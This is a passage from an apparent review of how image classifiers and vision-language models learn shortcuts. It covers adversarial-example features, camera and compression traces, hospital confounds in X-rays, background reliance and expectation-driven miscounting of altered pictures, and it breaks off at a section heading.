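| Altered pictures, target set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the clearest evidence. Under it, every picture labelled "cat" might show a dog, so a network that relied on the visible animal would learn to call dogs cats and would misclassify every ordinary test picture. The new network got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations added.

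Learning those patterns helped with ordinary pictures, so the pattern that makes the classifier label a dog a "cat" must also occur in unaltered pictures of cats. Patterns that only exploited a defect in the first classifier would not have helped, because they would have had nothing to do with how real cats differ from real dogs.

This would also explain why one alteration fools several networks, because networks trained on similar pictures would pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures. The designs that learned the most from these pictures were also the easiest to fool with examples made for the original classifier.

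### Objections to the "features" account

The alterations might also have added faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a simple model that could use only robust features. With random targets, the model classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so visible features explain part of that result. With the fixed rule, it classified 6.8% correctly, which is worse than guessing, so the objection does not undermine this stronger version of the experiment.

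*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that adversarial examples of the other kind also exist. These fooled one network about 99% of the time but a newly trained network less than 2% of the time, compared with 52% to 83% for standard adversarial examples. In a repeat of the relabelling experiment, a new network learned nothing useful from them and got less than 3% of ordinary pictures right, while networks trained on standard examples got 24% to 33% right.

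Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. The two groups differ so much in brightness that no small change can move a picture from one group to the other. But once the network had memorised the wrong labels, a tiny change to almost any test picture was enough to alter its answer. The fragility came from training, not from a hidden pattern in the pictures.

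In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that some adversarial examples are defects. Their claim was only that others come from useful features, so repairing the defects would not solve the problem.

Li, Wang and colleagues later questioned how useful the hidden patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), they argue that a real feature should help a model however it learns, while these patterns help mainly when it learns from labels. They made pictures that contained only the hidden patterns or only the robust features, and trained models on them in several ways. Trained on only the hidden patterns from a small version of ImageNet, a network that learned from labels kept 65% of the accuracy it reached with full pictures. A diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from pictures, kept 14%. Trained on only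 the robust features, the two models kept 88% and 86%.

Li and colleagues therefore call the hidden patterns shortcuts, tied to one way of training. They extracted the patterns from a network trained on labelled images, which may explain some of the gap. The finding doesn't contradict the relabelling experiment, because a shortcut can predict the labels well within one collection.

The hidden patterns are also sometimes meaningful to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give an adversarial image. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label at a rate well above chance.

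There is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples, according to Gorton and Lewis (2025) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They propose that a network represents more features than it has separate units for, so the features overlap, and a small change to one disturbs others. In toy models, changing the overlap changed how easily the network could be fooled, and vice versa. In ResNet-18, they tested only whether training against adversarial examples affected the overlap, and found that it did. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights.

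The 2019 experiments used ResNets and other networks of that period, mostly on tiny images. They show how adversarial examples can arise, but not how often one would succeed against a large vision-language model from 2026.

### Traces of the camera

A photograph can contain patterns that people cannot see even if nobody has tampered with it. Lenses and sensors leave slight traces, and so does the software that sharpens, resizes or compresses the photograph. These traces reach the model through its vision encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers used to classify it, find similar pictures or answer questions about it.

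In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders, both convolutional networks and transformers. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier to work out from its output how a picture had been taken and processed. With some vision-language encoders, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time about which of six levels of JPEG compression a picture had undergone. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail.

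The test for camera traces had to be stricter, because the subject of a photograph can indicate which camera took it. A long lens, for example, is more likely to be used to photograph a bird. The researchers therefore covered the middle 95% of every picture, leaving only a thin frame, and used different photographers for training and testing. With every vision-language encoder, the classifier still identified the camera's maker, out of nine, more than 20% of the time, and with some encoders more than 30%. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. The encoders clearly capture some information about the camera, but the classifier is far from reliable at identifying the maker.

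The traces can also affect what a model recognises. Ramos and colleagues classified pictures by finding the training pictures with the most similar encoder output. They then gave training pictures from the wrong categories the same compression as the test picture, and those from the right category different compression. Accuracy fell markedly for the most sensitive encoders, which were mainly vision-language models. When compression varied at random, accuracy was only slightly below normal, so the harm depends on whether the trace correlates with the category.

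The effect appeared with cameras too. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and had each encoder use the first photograph to find the second. All the encoders did worse when the other pictures in the search came from the same type of camera as the first photograph. One encoder that was otherwise nearly perfect then succeeded less than 85% of the time.

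Stojnić and colleagues, mostly the same team, looked for the cause in the training pictures. In a large collection of captioned photographs from the internet, pictures of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. A model that learns from labels or captions can lower its loss by using such differences.

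To test this, the researchers re-saved the ImageNet pictures with 22 different compression settings. They assigned one setting to each category and varied how often the pictures in that category had it. The closer the link, the more a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures relied on compression. When the link was strong, the network's accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures with the same link as the training set, so an ordinary held-out test would have made the worst network look like the best. The network also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, which the researchers had not linked to anything, so it had evidently learned to use faint traces in general.

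A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet encoded an image's compression in its early layers, but little of that information remained in the later ones. When compression was strongly linked to category in the training data, the later layers retained it.

Encoders such as CLIP are good at telling AI-generated pictures from real ones, and the experiments suggest that their sensitivity to such traces is part of the reason.

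Of the patterns in this section, camera and compression traces are the best documented in recent models. The two studies covered CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, whose relatives process images in many larger systems. DINOv2, which learns without labels or captions, was among the least sensitive to these traces. Both studies used encoders that anyone can download, so the figures may not apply to the closed commercial systems of 2026.

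### The hospital in the X-ray

The largest effects in the compression experiments came from links that the researchers created on purpose. Hospitals can create such links accidentally because they use different equipment and treat different patients. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, and a network could learn to tell X-rays from the two apart.

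The network trained on scans from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test scans, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH scans alone. Recognising the source of a scan does not help rank patients within one hospital, so the lower scores better reflect how well the network recognised pneumonia.

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, a preprint by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), reports that one strong cue for the source-recognising network was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the scans also revealed their source. When the researchers divided the scans into 49 regions, they found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH scan with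 at least 95% probability. They suggest that differences in how the hospitals take, process or compress their scans could be responsible.

Another network also learned to tell scans apart within a single hospital, Mount Sinai. It sorted portable X-rays by whether they came from the wards or the emergency department, and made no errors on 6,254 test scans. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so knowing the department helped predict the diagnosis. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency scans with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the scans by hand. A military dataset could have a similar fault if one type of drone had filmed mostly fighters and another mostly ordinary street life.

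Treatment can also leave a cue in a scan. Zech and colleagues mention that many NIH scans of a collapsed lung show the drain doctors insert to treat it. A network could learn to find the drain and then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

The study's networks for recognising hospitals and departments showed that the scans contained this information, but they were separate from the network that diagnosed pneumonia, so their success does not prove that the diagnostic network used it. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the rates of pneumonia. Compared with training on equal rates, training with nearly all the cases from Mount Sinai raised the score on held-out scans from 0.739 to 0.899 but lowered the score in Indiana from 0.732 to 0.641. All the diagnostic networks used one convolutional design, DenseNet-121, and scans reduced to 224 by 224 pixels.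 Newer medical models may behave differently, although the encoder studies give no reason to assume that a more recent design cannot detect which scanner was used.

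## Wolves on snow: recognising the scenery instead of the object

People can look through a classifier's answers without realising that the answers depend on scenery, even though scenery, unlike compression marks, is in plain view. The standard example is a program that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow. Its makers built it that way on purpose, which retellings sometimes leave out.

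### A classifier built to fail

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested whether people would recognise a bad classifier once they saw what its answers depended on. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 hand-picked pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier used features from an early layer of a pre-trained network, where filters respond mostly to small patterns such as edges and colours, so it had little chance of learning what a wolf looks like. It labelled 60 further pictures "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

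The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, the researchers' tool, which hides parts of a picture, records how the answer changes and marks the parts that mattered most. Afterwards only three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

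Ribeiro and colleagues write, "We trained this bad classifier intentionally". They studied whether people notice a shortcut, and their study doesn't show how often classifiers learn one by accident. The military ethicist French quotes their admission in *War and Technology*, a chapter on the dangers of trusting such systems. UCI (the University of California, Irvine), in its account of a talk by Singh, says only that a student made a classifier that "seemed to work—at first".

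The 2016 paper also includes an example of a flaw that the researchers did not create on purpose. In a public collection of internet posts about Christianity and atheism, author names and header lines happen to reveal which group a post came from. A text classifier trained on these posts scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on websites on the same subjects. When the researchers removed many of the misleading words and retrained it, it scored 88.6% on held-out posts and 69.0% on the websites. The version that did better on held-out posts therefore did worse on the websites.

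### Animals in new places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the service's top label was "cow", with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, "cow" was not among the top five labels, and in one case none of the five named an animal.

A few photographs are weak evidence, so the main experiment used camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to photograph whatever sets off a motion or heat sensor. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. The researchers used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. They trained a convolutional network on pictures from ten of the cameras, then tested it on pictures the same ten had taken on other days and on pictures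 from nine other cameras. The table gives the share of pictures the network misclassified.

| | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The mix of species was similar at the two groups of cameras, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. Cropping removes most of the scenery, and it halved the gap from 22 percentage points to 11. Even with cropping, the error rate more than doubled at new cameras, so scenery is only part of the explanation. Lighting and camera type differ between sites too. Cropping also makes small animals larger in the picture, which helps for reasons unrelated to the background.

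Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that accuracy sometimes collapses when a classifier is used in a new region, because the species change as well as the backgrounds. They propose using a general detector to find the animals and a classifier trained on a small set of local pictures to identify their species.

### Separating the object from its background

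Camera sites differ in many ways at once. For *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues isolated the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They sorted the pictures into nine broad categories, such as dog, vehicle and insect. In one version of the test, each object's new background came from another picture in its own category, and in the other it came from a picture in a random category. Cutting and pasting leaves the same rough edges in both versions, so a difference in accuracy must come from what the backgrounds show.

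Networks trained on all of ImageNet did 6 to 14 percentage points worse with random backgrounds, and networks trained on just the nine categories did 13 to 22 points worse. Networks trained on pictures without the object still classified 40% to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

The researchers then searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's category instead of the object's. The most misleading background overall, taken from a picture of an insect, made a ResNet-50 answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects. An opponent might look for these worst cases, but they would be much rarer by chance.

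The network seemed to need the background to classify about 35% of the original photographs, because it got the whole picture right but failed when the object was on a random background. That figure is probably too high. Moving an object to another background from its own category lowered these networks' accuracy by 6 to 11 points, so some of the failures come from the cutting and pasting. Xiao and colleagues also found that networks with higher ImageNet scores extracted more information from backgrounds, yet lost less accuracy when the background was misleading.

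Newer models still show the effect. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 of them, including vision transformers and versions of CLIP. They erased the object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gap, and pasted in objects from other categories. They also graded how badly each object fitted its scene, using the final-layer weights of ten trained classifiers. If u_i is a classifier's list of weights for category i, the distance between categories i and j is

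D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

The researchers put the ten classifiers' distances between categories on a common scale and averaged them. Two categories are close if the classifiers use similar features to recognise them, as with two kinds of bird. All 35 models became less accurate as the distance grew between the pasted object and the object originally in the scene. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the most distant pairs than for the closest.

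The smooth decline in accuracy depends partly on the measure of distance, since distances based on word meanings gave a different curve. The effect also varied with the background. Nature scenes mostly made mismatched objects harder to recognise, but accuracy rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, which were more often human surroundings.

Bersch and colleagues studied the internal workings of one vision transformer to see how its errors arose. In some errors, many patches of the image indicated the right object but the model's final answer was wrong, although the right category was almost always among its top five. In most of the extra errors at greater distances, few patches showed any sign of the object.

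Many models can recognise these objects if someone removes the scenery. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a separate program to outline everything in a picture, then classified a single cut-out object. This brought accuracy close to 100% on the random-background pictures of Xiao and colleagues. Choosing the right cut-out automatically when a picture contains several things is still an unsolved problem.

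### Difficult photographs and unusual poses

Pasted pictures can look odd, which might itself confuse a network. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by collecting 7,500 unedited photographs, known as ImageNet-A. They downloaded pictures in 200 ImageNet categories from public websites and discarded any that a pair of ResNet-50 networks classified correctly or came close to classifying correctly. They then chose clear pictures by hand from the rest. They started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, had 8,925 left after the networks' filter and kept 80.

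The researchers estimate that people can classify about 90% of the collection correctly. DenseNet-121, a network that was not used to select the pictures, got about 2% right, although ordinary networks score 90% or more on standard ImageNet pictures of the same categories. This result shows that different networks fail on the same photographs. It doesn't measure how well networks perform in everyday use, because the researchers kept only pictures that had already fooled a similar network.

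Hendrycks and colleagues viewed tens of thousands of candidate pictures and described several kinds of error. Some involved scenery or nearby objects, such as associating feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. Others came from colour or texture. Networks gave unrelated answers for successive frames of a swimming alligator, and classified other pictures of the same animal as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

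New models soon did much better on the collection. Radford and colleagues reported in 2021 that their largest CLIP model classified about 77% of its images correctly.

An object can also be unfamiliar because it is in an unusual pose. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn and colleagues (2019) used 3D computer models to make pictures of everyday objects, such as school buses, from many angles. Networks that recognised an object in its usual pose misclassified it in most others, including when a bus was on its side. These errors came from the pose rather than the background, but the cause may be similar, since photographs of school buses nearly always show them upright and on a road.

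### Polar bears on grass

CLIP models lose less accuracy than ImageNet networks on most of the usual difficult test sets. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that this comparison overstates CLIP's robustness, because those sets were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. They built CounterAnimal, a test set designed around CLIP's weaknesses, from about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal with hand-labelled backgrounds. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs. For each animal, the background on which the model was most accurate became the "easy" group, and the one on which it was least accurate became the "hard" group.

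| Animal | Easy background | Hard background |
|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow: 97.6% | Grass: 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water: 93.6% | Earth: 68.9% |
| Vulture | Sky: 87.8% | Tree: 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth: 56.9% | Hand: 17.0% |

That model's average accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy photographs to 37.0% on the hard ones. Its own errors had determined which photographs counted as easy or hard, so a large gap was guaranteed. Other CLIP models provide better evidence, and their accuracy fell by 9 to 24 percentage points. Larger models and models trained on more carefully filtered data had smaller drops, while more training data alone did not reliably help. ImageNet networks were affected less than CLIP, but the photographs were chosen for their effect on CLIP, so this doesn't show that ImageNet networks are more reliable in general.

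The groups differ in more than their backgrounds. For example, a vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined which parts of each picture CLIP relied on for its answer. They divided the picture into regions of similar content, blocked CLIP from using each region in turn, and measured how much this weakened the match between the picture and the label CLIP had chosen. They counted an error as background-driven if the important regions lay mainly outside the animal.

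The CLIP model they tested misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. But the share they attributed to the background was almost the same in both groups, at 6.2% and 7.3%. In 60% of the errors, the model confused the animal with a similar one, such as a jaguar with a cheetah. On this evidence, most of CounterAnimal's accuracy gap does not come from models mistaking scenery for an animal. The method may undercount subtler effects, though. If the animal alone could almost equally be a jaguar or a cheetah, a little evidence from the background can decide the answer, even when most of the evidence lies on the animal.

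Agarwal and colleagues also found that backgrounds matter a good deal when they vary more widely. They used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 categories into 20 settings each, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 percentage points compared with the original pictures, with drops ranging from almost nothing to more than 50 points depending on the category. The editing may also have altered the objects slightly, which would exaggerate the effect.

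### Finding the reliance in a trained model

One way to test whether a model relies on the background is to corrupt the background and leave the object intact. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) describes tests that add random noise only to regions showing a known spurious feature. When one background feature in pictures of loggerhead turtles was corrupted this way, accuracy fell from 97% to 23% for ResNet-50 and from 85% to 31% for a CLIP model. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models and found that categories with large accuracy gaps in one model tended to have large gaps in others (an average correlation of 0.69).

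Such tests require someone to suspect a particular feature first, but *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* presents a search that does not. The researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce part of the calculation inside a vision transformer. Only a few of the transcoder's units are active for any one picture, which makes it easier for a person to work out what each unit responds to, such as wheels or a grid pattern. The transcoder's weights indicate how strongly one of these concepts influences another. The search looks for concepts that strongly influence a category but seldom appear in pictures of it. It found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier researchers had found by inspection.

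The researchers checked their measure of influence by disabling the ten most influential concepts for each of 50 categories. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while disabling random concepts did not lower it. This supports the measure of influence but not the rule for calling a concept spurious. Under that rule, an influential concept counts as a genuine part of a category if it appears in most pictures of that category. If nearly every picture of a wolf contained snow, the search would classify snow as a genuine part of the wolf category. The researchers combined three photograph collections to reduce this risk, but all three may show animals in the same typical settings.

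The auditing method of Achara and colleagues can deal with scenery that is nearly always present, but an auditor has to name the suspected attribute in advance. It compares three networks:

- the network under examination
- a reference network trained for the same task on pictures in which the suspected attribute is roughly balanced
- a network trained to recognise the suspected attribute itself

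For each picture, the method maps which regions mattered to each network. If the same regions mattered to both the examined network and the attribute network, and the reference network does not account for them, the method marks them as a likely shortcut. It then groups pictures with similar maps, since one dataset can contain several shortcuts in different places.

In one test, the researchers trained a network to recognise blond hair in portraits where 90% of the blond people were women and 90% of the others were men. The network was meant to use the hair, but the suspected shortcut lay lower down, around the clothing and background. One group of pictures showed mostly blond men, who were rare in the training data, and the network misclassified nine of the group's ten most typical pictures. An auditor could therefore inspect the riskiest groups first. But covering the marked shortcut regions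 had inconsistent effects on the gap between the best and worst subgroups, so a map alone doesn't prove that a region caused the errors. The researchers had also planted the correlations themselves, and accidental ones may be harder to find.

Such searches also find problems unrelated to scenery. *From What to How* (2025) reports more than 220 failure cases in CLIP models, which an automatic search flagged and people then checked. Some involved spurious visual cues, while others involved words with two meanings, such as "crane", or writing in the picture.

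### When scenery is good evidence

Using the background isn't always a mistake. Xiao and colleagues note that people use it too, and may need to when an object is blurred or distorted. When Bersch and colleagues put objects on plain backgrounds, models' accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. When they showed models only the background, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 categories closest to the right one, roughly nine times the rate expected by chance.

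Probability theory gives a way to combine scenery with a view of the object. If the two kinds of evidence are independent for each animal, then

odds after seeing the picture = odds given the scenery × strength of the evidence from the animal

Suppose that in some region, an animal photographed on snow is nine times as likely to be a wolf as a husky. If a clear view of its face favours husky by 100 to 1, the combined odds are about 11 to 1 for husky, so the answer is husky with or without the snow. If the picture is blurred and favours husky by only 2 to 1, the combined odds are 4.5 to 1 for wolf, so wolf is the best available answer, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

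The same calculation goes wrong if the odds come from an unrepresentative collection. In the 20 hand-picked pictures, snow predicted the label perfectly, so nothing in training limited how much the classifier relied on it. The odds also become wrong after a distribution shift, such as a move to a town where huskies pull sledges and an animal on snow is probably a dog.

A classifier that relies on scenery is also a poor choice when the unusual cases matter most. A biologist who wants to know whether a species is spreading into new habitat needs a classifier that recognises the animal in places where it has not lived before. A model that relies heavily on habitat could score well on average and still miss those animals, just as a military detector could miss a tank parked somewhere unexpected.

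## Altered logos and extra legs: models that report what they expect

A classifier that relies on scenery does badly when an object is somewhere unusual. A vision-language model can make a similar mistake about the object itself, by answering from general knowledge instead of the picture. Developers usually build these models by joining a vision encoder to a language model, which has learned from internet text how many legs a dog has and how many stripes are in the Adidas logo. Vision-language models have largely replaced single-purpose classifiers for general use, and armed forces have begun to use language models in targeting.

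A model that counts the legs in an ordinary photograph of a dog gives the same answer as one that relies on the learned fact that dogs have four, so only an unusual picture can distinguish them. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives the example of a picture of a person skating on a wooden floor. BLIP-2, an early vision-language model, captioned it as someone skating on an ice rink.

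### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered familiar things so that the usual count was wrong. They used an image generator to make side views of 91 kinds of animal and add one leg to each, giving 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They checked the pictures by hand and kept only the clear ones. They also changed the stripes, points or circles in the logos of two shoe brands and three car brands, added or removed a star or stripe on national flags, and removed or replaced one piece on a chessboard set up for a new game. On other game boards they added or removed a whole row or column.

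One task required no knowledge of the world. The researchers drew grids in which the number of circles or tally marks increased regularly towards the centre, then broke the pattern in one cell. With a set of optical illusions, the collection contained 464 pictures, each in three sizes.

The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Earlier tests had often put the misleading idea into the question, which made it hard to tell whether the picture or the wording caused the error.

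The test covered five leading models of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures. The table gives their average results on the altered pictures. For the grids, the expected answer is the number the surrounding cells suggest.

| What the model had to count | Right | Expected answer | Other wrong answer |
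|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2% | 94% | 4% |
| Parts of a logo | 6% | 93% | 1% |
| Stars or stripes on a flag | 9% | 89% | 2% |
| Chess pieces | 26% | 68% | 6% |
| Rows or columns of a game board | 2% | 93% | 4% |
| Marks in the odd cell of a grid | 22% | 43% | 34% |

On average, the models answered correctly 17.05% of the time and gave the expected answer 75.70% of the time. These averages include the illusions, half of which were unaltered. The illusions came with yes-or-no questions, so guessing would have got half of them right. Without them, the averages are about 11% and 80%. Rewording the question as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" didn't help much, and the models were right on 25% of the altered pictures. People who took the test under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

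Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, ran a cleaner comparison on newer models. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of some clearly visible part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They kept most of the numbers small because models also miscount large numbers of ordinary things. Sixteen models, with their reasoning switched off, chose from four options. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, while the open model Gemma 4 31B got 64.6%.

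People scored 98.9% and 97.5% on the same pictures after seeing each for a few seconds. Those figures are based on the majority votes of 25 people, which hide individual mistakes, so a single person would probably do a little worse.

The models had more trouble with missing parts than with extra ones. They gave the usual count about two-thirds of the time when the researchers had removed something, such as one of four legs, and 22% to 36% of the time when the researchers had added something. Accuracy on altered pictures also varied by subject. It was 20% for insects and similar creatures and 82% for housing.

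Results for GPT-5 in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) vary just as widely. The model was right 15.1% of the time on altered counting pictures and gave the expected answer 84.5% of the time. It was right 85.1% of the time on altered industrial pictures, but only 31.5% on altered medical ones.

Vo and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Grok-4, which were newer than the five models in the main test, on their altered pictures and got similarly poor results. In *SABRE*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a new set, with toasters in laboratories, furry mugs and five-legged chairs, on which six recent models averaged between 17.8% and 31.3%. The researchers kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong, so the low scores show that models from different companies tend to make errors on the same pictures, as happened with the hand-picked photographs in ImageNet-A, but not how common such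 errors are.

### Circles, crossing lines and tangled ropes

A picture with extra legs contradicts what a model has learned. Models in 2024 also often failed at simple geometry, where they had no usual answer to fall back on. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested them on questions that a person can answer at a glance, such as whether two circles overlap, how many times two lines cross, and which letter of a word is circled in red. Their accuracy was 58%. In one example the survey reprints, three of four models named the wrong letter in "Acknowledgement".

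This test is now close to solved. According to Vo and colleagues, OpenAI claimed 90% for o3 and o4-mini when the models could crop and enlarge the pictures. Qwen reports 96.7% to 97.0% for three of its Qwen3.5 models, compared with 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the drawings are easy to generate in large numbers, and developers could train on similar ones. So a high score may not carry over to other kinds of picture.

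Scores on BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles based on skills that people develop before they can talk, have also risen when models are allowed to write code. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reported scores of 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, while people scored near 100% on most tasks. The best model counted stacked blocks correctly 20.5% of the time. *Kimi K3*, the documentation for an open model released in 2026, lists 90.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both using Python to process the pictures. Code seems to account for only part of that rise, since it improved the Qwen3.5 models' scores by 6 to 10 percentage points.

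Other puzzles remain very hard. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents 17 tasks that require an observer to look at the picture repeatedly. In one, the model must follow a rope from a green "S" through many crossings and list the labels along it. In another, it must count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial view. A program laid out each puzzle, so the researchers knew the exact answer, and an image generator then turned the layout into a realistic scene.

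Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 pictures. GPT-5.5 got nine right (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. With only five pictures per task, the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be chance. Coding agents that wrote their own image-processing programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. They did better on tasks that a program could solve reliably, but often failed to detect when a program gave a wrong result on a realistic picture.

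The most recent results are from *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026), which has 2,876 questions about everyday sights, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models, answering 65.6% of questions correctly in at least one of three tries, so its accuracy on a single try is lower. It scored 83.4% on telling fine details apart but only 27.5% on counting, and no other model did better on counting.

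Su and colleagues' selection of questions widens the gap. They included only questions that three people had answered correctly, then removed those that were easy for models, so the 65.6% applies to a set chosen to be difficult for models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 also have successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may score higher, and none of these tests includes Gemini 4.

### Does the detail reach the language model?

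The vision encoder could fail to capture a thin leg or a small badge, and some results fit this explanation. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, accuracy was lower for birds' legs than for mammals' thicker ones (1.0% against 2.5%), and much lower for logos on cars than for the larger logos on shoes (0.4% against 17.6%). But changing the image size made little difference.

To check the encoders directly, the researchers trained simple classifiers on their output. The classifiers were right 95.3% of the time on the leg-counting pictures, so the encoders had kept enough information to give the right answer. But the classifiers might have detected faint marks left by the image editor instead of the extra leg, since encoders are known to retain traces of how software has processed a picture. The method also requires access to the encoder, which the makers of closed models such as GPT-4.1 don't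 provide.

Alzahrani and colleagues found similar evidence inside open models. They measured attention, the weight a model gives each part of the picture as it produces an answer. When a model wrongly gave the usual count, it put less weight on the parts it was supposed to count. When they raised that weight, the model made fewer errors, so the encoder had not lost the parts altogether.

Lost detail is a more plausible explanation for the errors on ropes and circles, where there is no usual answer, than for the errors on altered pictures. The pattern of errors on altered pictures suggests that the models report what they expect to see.

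### Knowledge that overrides the picture

In the multiple-choice test by Alzahrani and colleagues, 77% of the mistakes on altered pictures were the usual count. A model that simply counted badly would spread its mistakes over several numbers. An even spread over the three wrong options would put about 33% of the mistakes on each.

Recognising the subject seems to trigger the error. When Vo and colleagues removed the background or other familiar surroundings from their pictures and asked the same questions, expected answers fell from 76% to 35% and correct answers rose from 17% to 38%. Other wrong answers rose from 7% to 27%. Correct answers therefore made up only about half of the shift away from expected ones, so the models were also poor at counting when they had less to recognise.

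Accuracy hardly changed when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, so the picture alone was enough to trigger the usual count. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. No text on the internet describes the patterns in the grids, yet more than half of the wrong answers there still matched the surrounding cells. A model can therefore base a wrong answer on the rest of the picture as well as on what it has learned.

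Giving the usual count can be a sensible choice. Suppose a model miscounts the legs of a normal dog as five in one photograph out of 100, and only one dog in 100,000 really has five legs. Of the photographs in which the model counts five, about 1,000 will show a normal dog for every one that shows a five-legged dog:

(1/100) / (1/100,000) = 1,000

"Four" is then the best answer, even though the model counted five. A warning that the pictures may be altered greatly changes the odds. Alzahrani and colleagues gave the models this warning and told them to count only what was visible. Average accuracy rose to just 53.8%, so reasonable reliance on the usual count explains only a small part of the problem.

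It is unclear whether larger models rely on expectation more or less. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of two model families tended to do worse on altered pictures, while Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger versions did better in most of the families they tested. Training models to count seems to help. Two models whose developers had done this averaged 36% on Vo and colleagues' pictures, about twice the score of the five leading models, and gave the expected answer less than half as often.

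### Too little looking

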